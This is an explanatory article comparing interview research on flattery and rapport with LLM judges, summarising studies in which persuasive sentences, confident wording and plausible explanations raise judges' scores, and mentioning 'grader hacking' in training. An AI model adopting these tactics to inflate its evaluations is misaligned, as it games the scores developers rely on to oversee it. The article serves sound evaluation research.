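# What employment interview research teaches about making LLM judges resistant to rapport and flattery

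## Interviews and LLM judges as measuring instruments

In an employment interview, one or more interviewers question a job applicant and rate the answers to help an employer decide whom to hire. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores or compares the outputs of AI models, usually under written instructions. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that in several cases an LLM grader was at least as accurate as non-expert people and cost less than a thousandth as much.

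Interviewers and LLM judges both score a party that stands to gain from a high score, and both can respond to friendliness, flattery and other things unrelated to quality. Interview researchers have worked on this problem for decades and tested many remedies. Whether we should expect a remedy to work on an LLM judge too depends on how similar interviewers and LLM judges are as measuring instruments.

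### What an interview score is worth

Employers use an hour or so of interview answers to predict how a person will work over the following years. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) describe the interview's purpose as establishing a person's qualifications so that an employer can make a decision. Researchers test the prediction by correlating interview ratings with a measure of job performance, often a supervisor's rating. That correlation is the interview's criterion validity, which is how well its scores predict the intended outcome.

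A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 1, performance rises in a perfect straight line with the interview rating; at 0 there is no such trend at all. Levashina and colleagues follow a common convention that calls 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large, but those labels don't convey much to someone who has to hire. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe a more readable version, which goes back to a 1994 article by Dunlap. Pick two applicants at random. How likely is it that the one with the higher interview rating is also the better worker? If ratings and performance jointly follow a bell curve, the answer for a correlation r is

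P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 50 percent, or chance, for a correlation of 0, 56 percent for 0.2, and 63 percent for 0.4. The same formula covers an employer who hires only from the better-rated half of the applicants. With those correlations, 56 or 63 of every hundred hires will perform above the median of the whole pool, compared with 50 if the employer hired at random. Correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 are realistic, since Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put the average validity at 0.42 for structured interviews, in which questions and scoring follow rules set in advance, and at 0.19 for unstructured ones. The difference between 56 and 63 is worthwhile over several hundred hires, but neither figure justifies much confidence about a single applicant.

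Reliability, a separate property, is the degree to which repeated ratings or different raters give the same result. *The Employment Interview* (Judge, Higgins and Cable, 2000) cites a pooled analysis of 111 studies in which reliability averaged 0.59 for highly structured interviews with one interviewer and 0.37 for unstructured ones. Low reliability limits how well ratings can predict other outcomes. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, which is about 0.61 for a reliability of 0.37.

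High reliability, however, does not guarantee validity. Suppose two interviewers each rate the same four applicants 5, 4, 2 and 1. They agree completely, so reliability is perfect. For simplicity, assume the employer hires all four. A year later, a supervisor rates their work 2, 3, 3 and 2, so the correlation between interview rating and performance is 0. Perhaps both interviewers were scoring how self-assured each applicant sounded. A third interviewer with the same habit would have produced the same ranking and made the panel look even more convincing.

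In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper on LLM judges, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish random error, which changes from one rating to the next and lowers reliability, from systematic error, which pushes ratings in a consistent direction and damages validity. Averaging over more raters reduces random error but not any error the raters share. Charm that works on most interviewers causes systematic error, so adding interviewers may do little to reduce it.

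### How an LLM judge works

A judging run starts with a task the evaluated model had to do, such as answering a customer's question about refunds, and the output it produced. Software puts both into the judge's input with a rubric, the written criteria and score levels the judge has to apply, and sometimes a reference answer for comparison. The judge returns a score, often with an explanation.

OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, gives a small example of an LLM judge. The instructions tell the judge to return 1 if the model's answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the two are somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. A second message has slots for the reference and the model's answer, which the software fills in. If the judge replies with something other than a number, the software records a 0.

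That example is pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one output by itself. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and chooses the better one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) used pairwise judges prompted to reply with only one letter, A or B. The researchers also recorded the probability that each judge assigned to each letter, which gave them a graded measure of preference.

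Pairwise verdicts are relative, so the better of two bad answers still wins. Dev and colleagues add that the method is of limited use when there is no second response or the user needs a finer scale. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges marking students' mathematics, links pairwise judging with collecting preferences for training, and pointwise judging with work that needs an absolute score, such as marking against a rubric. An interviewer who fills in a rating form for each applicant is judging pointwise.

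The measuring instrument includes the judge's rubric as well as the model. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. In its example, a shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. A judge with a vague rubric for helpfulness, factuality and clarity may give high marks to a fluent reply that promises 60 days.

Developers use the resulting scores to benchmark models and to train them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Developers average each model's scores over the tasks and compare the averages, without changing the models. In training, the judge scores a model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model whose scores are used to train another model is called a reward model. Developers can also train models on pairwise verdicts.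 *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes training methods that learn from a judge's choice between two responses. OpenAI built its graders for both testing and training, but it is now withdrawing them along with the services they support.

LLM judges also provide real counterparts to the four applicants. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments. They note that a judge which always picked the answer in position A would agree with itself perfectly. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, showed a weaker form of this bias. They repeated their own verdicts with a reliability of at least 0.95, yet when the researchers showed every pair in both orders, they favoured one position about 62.5 and 69 percent of the time respectively, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge.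 Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly at 50 percent in the same test.

Agreement between different judges can also mislead. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as the correct answer to each question. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would have been expected. Some of the 51 were hard for people too, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from nine independent judges.

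Consistency tests alone would not expose such faults. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a thermometer welded to one reading is perfectly consistent. They edited scientific claims in two ways, changing either just the style or how far the claim went beyond its evidence. On average, their seven judges correctly kept the same verdict after 94.5 percent of the stylistic edits, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the substantive ones.

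### Matching the parts

| Role | Employment interview | LLM judging |
|---|---|---|
| Party under assessment | Candidate | Evaluated model |
| Scorer | Interviewer | LLM judge |
| What the party responds to | Question | Prompt (the text that sets the task) |
| What the scorer sees | Answer | Output |
| Rules for scoring | Rating form | Rubric |
| What the score should track | Job performance | True quality |

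Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, similarly compares LLM judging to an exam, with the response as the examinee, the rubric as the test and the judge as the scorer. An exam is the closer match in one respect, because many LLM judges read a finished text without asking questions, and Levashina and colleagues use the word "interview" only for spoken exchanges and count written ones as tests. Interview research is still the richer source on flattery, because interviewers usually interact with the people they rate.

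Zhu also gives a reason to be careful when borrowing the statistics. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points, and Zhu computed KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items. The judge's verdicts gave 0.5223 and the correct verdicts gave 0.5231, although the judge had erred on 4.72 percent of the points. The coefficient depended mostly on the set of answers, particularly on how much they differed in quality, so it was not a measure of the judge's accuracy. Measuring how often a judge is right requires answers whose correct marks are already known.

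That requirement makes job performance and true quality the loosest match in the table. An employer eventually sees how a new hire works out, if only through a supervisor's imperfect rating. A model's essay or advice may have no later outcome to observe, so developers compare the judge with human graders instead. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends frequent calibration against human graders for subjective work. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings are often questionable themselves, with vague instructions and undefined criteria. A judge that agrees with human graders has only agreed with other raters, and the four applicants illustrate how little such agreement can show about true quality.

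### Where the match may break down

An interviewer who hears an applicant say "give me the top score" takes it as a remark by the applicant, which may be persuasive but doesn't change the rating form. An LLM judge is trained to follow instructions, and it receives its own instructions and the output it evaluates in one input, as in OpenAI's example. Labels mark which part is which, but they protect the score only to the extent that the model follows them. The judge may therefore obey an instruction that appears in the output.

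Copies of a judge also share errors, probably more than human interviewers do. Interviewers have different histories, but repeated runs of one judge use the same model, so flattery that moves one run is likely to move the others. Even judges trained separately can share errors. Hossain and colleagues compared judges that differed only in the random seed of their training and found that their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. A judge can also share errors with the model it evaluates. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake themselves. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially models from the same company as the judge.

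The remaining difference is the amount of practice. An applicant may get some coaching but faces a given interviewer only once or twice, whereas the same judge can score a model thousands of times during training. Training adjusts the model towards higher scores after each round, so the model may learn to exploit even a small weakness in the judge. OpenAI calls this "grader hacking" and advises developers to look for models that score well with the model grader but poorly with human experts.

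## How ingratiation and rapport raise interview ratings

An applicant gets far less practice against an interviewer than a model can get against an LLM judge, but a single conversation still offers many chances to influence the rating. Psychologists use the term impression management for behaviour meant to control how others see us. It includes flattery and invented work experience, but also an honest account of a successful project. Rapport, the friendly relation that often grows out of small talk before the questions, can raise ratings even when the applicant isn't trying to win anyone over. Interviewers usually start the small talk to put applicants at ease, so it makes sense to examine the effects of rapport separately from those of impression management.

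### The tactics

Researchers divide impression management into assertive tactics, which build up a good image, and defensive tactics, which repair a damaged image. For example, if a missed deadline comes up, an applicant may offer an excuse, which puts the blame elsewhere, or a justification, which accepts responsibility but argues there were good reasons.

Assertive tactics can focus on the applicant or on the interviewer. Applicants use self-promotion, the main self-focused tactic, to look competent, for instance by claiming credit for a team's results. They use ingratiation, which focuses on the interviewer, to be liked. Kleinmann and Klehe, in *Selling Oneself*, give flattering the interviewer and stressing common values as examples. Stressing common values is similar to opinion conformity, in which an applicant claims to share the interviewer's views. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression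 Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, also count favours as an other-focused tactic, though employees have more chances to do favours for a boss than applicants have to do them for an interviewer.

These tactics can be honest or deceptive. Levashina and colleagues describe four deceptive forms: slight image creation, which embellishes real experience; extensive image creation, which invents it; image protection, which hides something damaging; and deceptive ingratiation, which is insincere praise. An interviewer may have no way to tell the honest version from the deceptive one, because "I have admired this company for years" sounds the same whether or not it is true.

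Nearly all applicants try to manage the impression they make. *Beyond validity*, by Melchers, Ingold and colleagues, reviews a field study in which all applicants used self-focused tactics, about half used other-focused ones and a fifth used defensive ones. In another study, more than 90 percent of undergraduates admitted to some deceptive tactic. In a third, 44 percent of applicants said they had embellished and 21 percent said they had invented something. Melchers and colleagues explain this with signalling theory. Interviewers cannot directly observe an applicant's skills or past failures, so they have to rely on signals, many of which the applicant chooses.

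### From a compliment to a higher score

Ingratiation is usually thought to raise ratings indirectly. A compliment makes the interviewer like the applicant, and a shared opinion makes the two seem similar. Either impression leads the interviewer to expect that the applicant will fit the job and the organisation, and so to give a higher rating. Self-promotion works more directly. Peck and Levashina suggest that it gives the interviewer ready-made evidence of competence, which saves the effort of working out how competent the applicant is.

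Liking an applicant could also raise scores for qualities unrelated to likeability. *First Impressions at Work*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled results from 204 samples in 145 earlier studies. People tended to form one broad evaluation of a new acquaintance, and their impressions of supposedly distinct qualities were consistently positively correlated. This is a halo effect, in which one overall impression spreads into ratings of separate qualities. Brian Swider, who led the work, told the trade magazine HRD that it is very uncommon to find someone really smart but not like them. Flattery that makes an interviewer like an applicant might therefore also raise the applicant's score for problem-solving.

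The role of perceived fit is harder to establish. A few of the studies that Peck and Levashina pooled used a judgment of fit between person and job as the interview rating itself. Such studies can show that tactics and perceived fit are correlated, but not that tactics affect the rating through perceived fit.

### How strong the effect is

Peck and Levashina's meta-analysis covers 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015. For other-focused tactics in interviews, 12 results from 1,277 people gave an average correlation with the rating of 0.13, or 0.17 after a correction for unreliable measurement. For self-focused tactics, 20 results from 2,515 people gave 0.17, or 0.24 after correction. The correction estimates what the correlation would be with perfectly reliable measures:

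corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the tactic measure × reliability of the rating)

If both reliabilities were 0.77, for example, an observed 0.13 would be corrected to 0.17. Peck and Levashina estimated reliability with coefficient alpha, which reflects how well the items on one form agree with each other but misses errors that vary from one occasion to another, such as a rater's mood. They note that using alpha can make the correction too small, while their method of combining several measures can make it too large.

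The correlations vary widely across settings. Peck and Levashina report 80 percent credibility intervals, which estimate the range that holds the true correlation in 80 percent of settings, of −0.03 to 0.37 for other-focused tactics and −0.08 to 0.56 for self-focused ones. For other-focused tactics, the average correlation is very probably positive, because its 95 percent confidence interval, which shows how precisely the studies have located the average, runs from 0.08 to 0.26. Still, in some settings the tactics have no effect or lower ratings. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, that happens in about one setting in seven for other-focused tactics and one in six for self-focused tactics.

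Experience explains some of the variation. Across all tactics, the corrected correlation was 0.36 for people already in the labour market and 0.15 for students, although the two groups used the tactics about equally often. Peck and Levashina suggest that impression management may be a learned skill. If so, a model might also learn it during training. For other-focused tactics alone, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.14, but the 0.25 comes from only two results. Ingratiation also seems to work outside the laboratory, with a correlation of 0.20 when a real job was at stake and 0.15 when none was. The tactics had more effect on the interviewers they were aimed at than on observers.

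These correlations don't prove that the tactics caused the higher ratings. People with real achievements have more to promote, and an applicant may pay more compliments when the conversation is already going well.

Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, found an average correlation of 0.47 between impression management and interview ratings, much higher than Peck and Levashina's 0.22 for self-focused and other-focused tactics together. A heavier statistical correction probably doesn't explain the difference. Peck and Levashina quote the 2009 averages for field and laboratory studies as 0.36 and 0.30. An overall average can't exceed both of these, so the 0.47 probably includes a correction that they lack. That correction would raise the 2009 figure by roughly the same proportion as Peck and Levashina's correction raised theirs, from 0.16 to 0.22. Before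 any correction, the 2009 figures were already about twice as high as Peck and Levashina's.

Most of the gap must then come from the studies that went into each average. Peck and Levashina searched nine journals from 1990 onwards for only the phrase "impression management". About two thirds of their interview results came from students, for whom the tactics worked least well. Barrick and colleagues found that self-presentation had particularly strong effects in unstructured interviews, so including a larger share of these interviews would also raise the average. We can't tell from the two meta-analyses how much each difference contributed.

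For flattery, 0.17 is a better starting point than 0.47, because 0.47 does not separate ingratiation from self-promotion. Levashina and colleagues pooled only structured interviews and also found an uncorrected 0.13 for other-focused tactics. Peck and Levashina summarise a meta-analysis in which Higgins, Judge and Ferris found higher values for ingratiation, 0.21 in the field and 0.33 in the laboratory, but often mixed interview ratings with measures of success at work.

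### What a correlation of 0.17 does to one score

Suppose interviewers rate applicants on a five-point scale, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.8. One applicant flatters more than average by one standard deviation, which means more than about 84 percent of the others. If the relation is linear, the expected rating is

mean + r × (standard deviations above average in flattery) × (standard deviation of the ratings)

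which here is 3 + 0.17 × 1 × 0.8, or 3.14. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations and adds the applicant's chance of finishing in the best-rated fifth, assuming that flattery and ratings jointly follow a bell curve. With no correlation at all, that chance would be 20 percent.

| Correlation | What it represents | Expected rating | Chance of finishing in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
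| −0.03 | Other-focused tactics, low end of the 80 percent interval | 2.98 | 19% |
| 0.13 | Other-focused tactics, observed average | 3.10 | 24% |
| 0.17 | Other-focused tactics, corrected average | 3.14 | 25% |
| 0.37 | Other-focused tactics, high end of the 80 percent interval | 3.30 | 31% |
| 0.47 | All impression management, Barrick and colleagues | 3.38 | 34% |

The observed correlation of 0.13 is strictly the right one for an actual rating form, since real ratings contain the error that the correction removes, but with either figure the gain is about a tenth of a point. By Dunlap's formula, a correlation of 0.17 means that, of two applicants picked at random, the one who flatters more gets the higher rating 55 percent of the time. Flattery may decide between two similar candidates close to a cut-off, but it won't rescue a poor one.

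A tenth of a point matters more when it recurs. If a judge gave one model the same small bonus for flattery on every task of a benchmark, averaging the scores would not remove the bonus, and that model could rank clearly above another of equal quality.

### Small talk and first impressions

Even highly structured interviews often begin with a few minutes of small talk about the traffic or the weather. In *Initial evaluations in the interview*, Barrick, Swider and Stewart (2010) found that applicants who made a better impression at this stage received higher ratings at the end of the interview (a correlation of 0.42) and more internship offers (0.22). The 0.42 is not directly comparable with the 0.17 for ingratiation, because it relates an interviewer's first opinion of an applicant to the same interviewer's later opinion, and people's later opinions tend to match their earlier ones.

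Early impressions of competence explained 5 percent of the variation in later evaluations beyond what liking and perceived similarity explained. The figure was the same whether the later evaluation came from the same interviewer, a different one, or one who had skipped the small talk. Liking and similarity were not significantly related to different interviewers' judgments. If flattery works mainly through liking, much of its effect may be limited to the interviewer who was flattered, so a second interviewer would offer some protection. Copies of one LLM judge would offer less because they share their errors.

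The agreement about competence may mean that the first interviewer noticed something real within minutes, or that the same confident voice impressed everyone. Swider, Barrick and Harris (2016), in *Initial Impressions*, tried to separate these explanations in 163 mock interviews. Fradera (2016), in *Psychologists have looked into the importance of the pre-interview chitchat*, describes the design. Interviewers chatted with each applicant, an accountancy student, for a few minutes, noted a first impression, and then asked 12 standardised questions and scored the answers. Separate expert raters scored the same answers from video that left out the small talk, and also gave each student an image score for appearance, voice and body language.

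Interviewers tended to give students who had made a good first impression higher scores than the experts' scores would have predicted. The experts had judged the same answers, so the excess looks like bias. It was greatest among students with high image scores. But first impressions also correlated with the experts' scores, which the small talk could not have influenced. Swider and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the influence of first impressions overlapped with job-related content. The impressions had partly predicted how good the answers would be, and the interviewers then counted the impressions again when they scored those answers.

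The effect of first impressions faded as the interview went on. Swider told HRD in *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds* that they were strongly related to scores on the first handful of questions and basically unrelated to scores on the last. But employers usually average the scores, so the early effect carried into the overall rating. According to Swider, it was enough to move some borderline candidates into or out of the top 20 percent who would get a second interview.

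First impressions may last longer outside a 12-question interview. Swider told HRD that impressions from the first few minutes had a correlation of 0.51 with impressions of the same person at least a month later. The link between early impressions and outcomes such as hiring and performance started at around 0.5 and fell to roughly 0.3 after a month. Communication style, such as tone of voice and facial expression, predicted these impressions best, and the content of a person's words or CV predicted them worst. Content may still matter more once formal questioning begins. The University of Florida's *First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions* (2026) acknowledges that the study cannot show that impressions caused the later outcomes.

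Whether an employer should remove the influence of first impressions depends partly on the job. Barrick, Dustin and colleagues found in *Candidate characteristics driving initial impressions during rapport building* that early impressions affected later evaluations whether or not those impressions were clearly relevant to the job. Fradera mentions verbal skill and extraversion as two traits behind a good first impression, and both can help a salesperson. Swider described a company with many customer-facing jobs. It formally scored first impressions and found that candidates who scored well tended to perform better once hired.

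Some researchers make a similar case for impression management itself. Kleinmann and Klehe put 129 people through a simulated selection day, with separate pairs of raters scoring the interview answers, the impression management and the later work tasks. Impression management in the interview correlated positively with performance on those tasks. Melchers and colleagues add that applicants who are better at working out what a question is meant to measure get higher interview ratings and do better in job simulations, perhaps because employees also have to work out what others expect of them. The argument is reasonable for a management trainee, who works largely with people, but it would be much weaker for a model whose task is to write correct code, because guessing what the judge wants does not improve the code.

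### Whether interviewers notice

Interviewers often fail to recognise impression management, which makes it hard to discount. In five experiments reported in *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview* (Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina, 2015), 246 professional and 270 novice interviewers watched videos and coded the tactics as they occurred. They often failed to identify the tactics correctly, and had more trouble with deceptive tactics than with honest ones. Professional experience made no difference. In UM Today's *Dealing with faking in job interviews* (2014), Roulin said that interviewers correctly detect only about 20 percent of the tactics applicants use, yet many professionals believe they can tell when an applicant is lying, and usually attribute this to gut feeling.

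Experienced interviewers may just be more suspicious. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a study in which they were no better than novices at spotting lies but judged more of the clips to be dishonest. *Individual Differences Predicting Impression Management Detection in Job Interviews* (Roulin, 2016) tested 250 people and found that neither cognitive ability nor a trusting or honest disposition independently predicted how well they detected impression management. Trusting people did better if they also had high cognitive ability, and trusting people with low cognitive ability did worst.

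Lying can still lower an applicant's score. In *Managing and Creating an Image in the Interview*, Swider, Barrick and colleagues (2012) found that final scores in mock interviews correlated at 0.20 with self-promotion, but at −0.11 with embellishment and −0.19 with invention. This may be because weaker candidates invent more. Roth, Klehe and Willhardt (2021), in *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire*, offer another explanation, which doesn't require the interviewer to identify a lie. Deceptive answers seemed less plausible, and less plausible answers got lower ratings. However, an earlier study reviewed by Levashina and colleagues found that invented experience improved interview outcomes.

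An insincere compliment probably gives an interviewer fewer details to doubt than an invented project, which needs dates, colleagues and results. *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews* studied 164 real interviews at Swiss recruiting agencies and found that the tactics interviewers thought they saw did not match the ones applicants reported using. Interviewers gave lower ratings to applicants they suspected of embellishing, but their suspicions of insincere flattery were unrelated to the ratings.

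## How flattery and persuasion raise LLM judges' scores

Most LLM judges never converse with the model they evaluate, but the output they read can contain a compliment, a plea for leniency or a claim that an expert approved the answer. The effect of such a sentence is easier to measure than the effect of ingratiation in an interview. Researchers add the sentence to an answer, change nothing else and have the same judge score both versions. Any difference beyond the judge's normal variation must come from the sentence, whereas the correlations from interviews could not establish that ingratiation caused a difference in ratings.

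### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, used this method on mathematics, where tone doesn't affect whether an answer is right. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, from elementary arithmetic to college-level problems, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. People checked that each solution still followed a coherent line of reasoning. Fourteen LLM judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence, and replied with only a number.

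The sentences used seven tactics. The table shows how each tactic changed the scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 gave on six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per tactic. Hwang and colleagues averaged only the cases in which the score rose, so the last column gives the average change across all 24.

| Tactic | What the added sentence does | Cases with a higher score | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 |
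|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the judge has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Mentions the effort put into the answer and asks for fair treatment in return | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Suggests that agreement fits the judge's role and values | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims an expert's approval | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise or insight | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
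| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Admits flaws and pleads effort or hardship | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

Flattery was one of the weaker tactics. A 1.2 percent rise on a score of 3.5 is 0.04 points, which shrinks to about 0.01 points when the cases where flattery failed or backfired are included.

The judges behind that average responded to flattery differently. Three small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 1B, gave flattering solutions higher scores on all six benchmarks. GPT-4o gave them lower scores on five of the six, by 0.8 to 2.2 percent. Perhaps GPT-4o treated a compliment as a sign of a weak solution, much as interviewers mark down applicants they suspect of embellishing. Claims of majority support also lowered GPT-4o's scores, on all six benchmarks, but appeals to reciprocity raised them on five, by as much as 4.2 percent. Larger models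 were not reliably more resistant, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was swayed more often than the 8-billion one.

Even without persuasion, the judges gave these wrong solutions average scores between 2.45 and 4.40 out of 5. Some credit was legitimate because the instructions also asked about clarity and completeness, but giving wrong solutions an average of 4.40 is a more serious failure than being swayed by flattery.

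Pairwise judging did not remove the effect. Hwang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 14B compare two solutions to each of 100 questions, in both orders, and added persuasion to only one solution. That solution's share of wins rose from 36 percent to between 40.5 and 42 percent for five of the tactics, and fell slightly for pity. The share of ties fell by about as much as the share of wins rose, and the other solution lost hardly any wins. The researchers report a rise for six of the seven tactics, which must include flattery, but they give no figure for it.

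Combining two tactics raised scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. With Qwen 2.5 14B, consistency alone raised scores by an average of 2.4 percent over the six benchmarks and flattery alone by 1.1 percent, but together they raised them by 5.5 percent. Consistency and identity, the strongest pair, raised them by 7.8 percent. These figures come from a list of the ten most effective of 21 pairs, so the unlisted pairs raised scores less.

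### A lower threshold for every answer

All the solutions in that experiment were wrong, so we can't tell how persuasion would have affected the scores of correct ones. A judge can still rank answers correctly if flattery raises all their scores equally, but the ranking gets worse if flattery raises only the scores of bad answers.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They asked 14 multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, to judge whether answers to questions about images were correct. The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. Each judge saw every answer both alone and with several kinds of explanation. The plain kind gave reasons for the answer without deliberate persuasion.

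On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 29.7 percent when they saw a plain one. They also rejected fewer of the correct answers when they saw a plain explanation, 12.6 percent compared with 23.3 percent without one.

Cai and colleagues analysed these rates with signal detection theory, which assumes that a judge assigns each answer a degree of plausibility and accepts every answer above a threshold. Discriminability (d′) measures how far apart correct and wrong answers lie on the plausibility scale. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means a more lenient judge.

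d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. For the average rates above, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and found that plain explanations lowered the criterion by an average of 0.39, with no clear change in discriminability. The judges were about as good as before at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but more willing to accept both.

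Despite this shift, overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3 percent, because the judges' gains on correct answers offset most of their losses on wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. The lower threshold also distorts a comparison between two models if only one explains its answers, because the judge is more lenient toward that model.

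The content of the explanation mattered more than its presence. Generic text that could have accompanied any image made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Of the wrong answers that judges had called definitely incorrect without an explanation, they accepted 36 to 39 percent when a plausible explanation was added and 10 percent when the generic text was added.

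Deliberate persuasion added almost nothing to the effect of a plain explanation. Cai and colleagues had a model rewrite the explanations with 41 persuasive techniques, including compliments, favours and threats. The rewritten versions lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by an average of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for a plain explanation. Compliments lowered it by 14.3 points when the model writing the explanation could see the image and by 12.8 when it could not. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the effect.

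This may help explain why flattery had so little effect in the mathematics experiment. The wrong solutions already contained coherent reasoning, which may have caused most of the score inflation before the judge reached the compliment.

### Confident and hedged interview answers

Sounding confident can also raise an answer's score, even when no sentence is aimed at the judge. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated job interviews in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* They wrote two answers to each of 100 interview questions, one confident and one hedged with phrases such as "I think", and tried to keep the content the same. Seven LLMs rated the answers from 1 to 5 in interviews of ten questions each.

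Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about 20 percent lower. Kharchenko and colleagues put the penalty for hedging at 25.6 percent, but that is roughly how much higher the confident answers scored. All seven models scored confident answers higher, by about 0.4 to 1.3 points. The largest gap came from Llama 3.3 70B, a much bigger model than most of the others.

Some of the gap may be legitimate, because the paired answers sometimes differ in content. In one pair about juggling several projects, the confident candidate mentions using task management tools and the hedged candidate does not. Hedging can also carry information. In another pair, which the researchers treat as equivalent, one candidate learned about a company's recent expansion and the other only believes they saw something about it. An interviewer could reasonably prefer the first. The difference of 0.67 points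 therefore probably overstates the effect of style alone, although it is many times larger than the effect of flattery in the mathematics experiment.

Favoring confident answers can also be unfair to groups that hedge more. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3.

### Comparing the tactics with those used on interviewers

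Interviewers' ratings were linked somewhat more strongly to self-focused tactics, such as self-promotion, than to other-focused ones, such as flattery. The results for LLM judges partly match this pattern. Confident wording, which is close to self-promotion, had a much larger effect than flattery, though the two were tested on different judges and different tasks. In the mathematics experiment, a claim of expert approval, which also promotes the answer, raised scores more than flattery did.

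But the order doesn't hold for every kind of ingratiation. Appeals to the judge's identity, which resemble an applicant emphasising shared values, did slightly better over all 24 cases than claims of expert approval. Reciprocity, which resembles doing someone a favour, did better still. A developer who tested a judge only with compliments would underestimate how much ingratiation can raise its scores.

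Consistency, the strongest tactic, has no obvious counterpart in the interview studies. Interviewers remember something about their earlier ratings and would find it odd for a stranger to cite them. An LLM judge that scores each answer in a separate run usually has no record of its past scores, so it can't check an answer's claims about them.

The effect sizes are not directly comparable because interview correlations reflect natural differences in how much applicants flatter, while the LLM experiments add one fixed sentence. The causes may also differ. An interviewer may come to like the applicant, whereas Hwang and colleagues suggest that LLMs may mirror social conventions in their training conversations, such as returning a favour. They did not test this explanation.

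### What has changed with newer judges

The judges in the mathematics experiment are now old, and newer ones do better on some tests. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) compiled tests for twelve biases of LLM judges, which include favoring answers that are said to have majority support or that carry fake citations, but do not include favoring flattery. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave nine of these tests to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2026 judges hardly ever changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed.

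Cheaper judges could bring back old weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and several favoured an answer that was said to be most people's preference. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

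Plausible explanations still mislead many recent judges. In the study by Cai and colleagues, the eight judges with publicly available weights rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw an explanation. For four of the six proprietary judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the drop was between 4 and 13 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became better at rejecting wrong answers, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images. The researchers ran the proprietary models with as little reasoning as each allowed, so they might do better with more.

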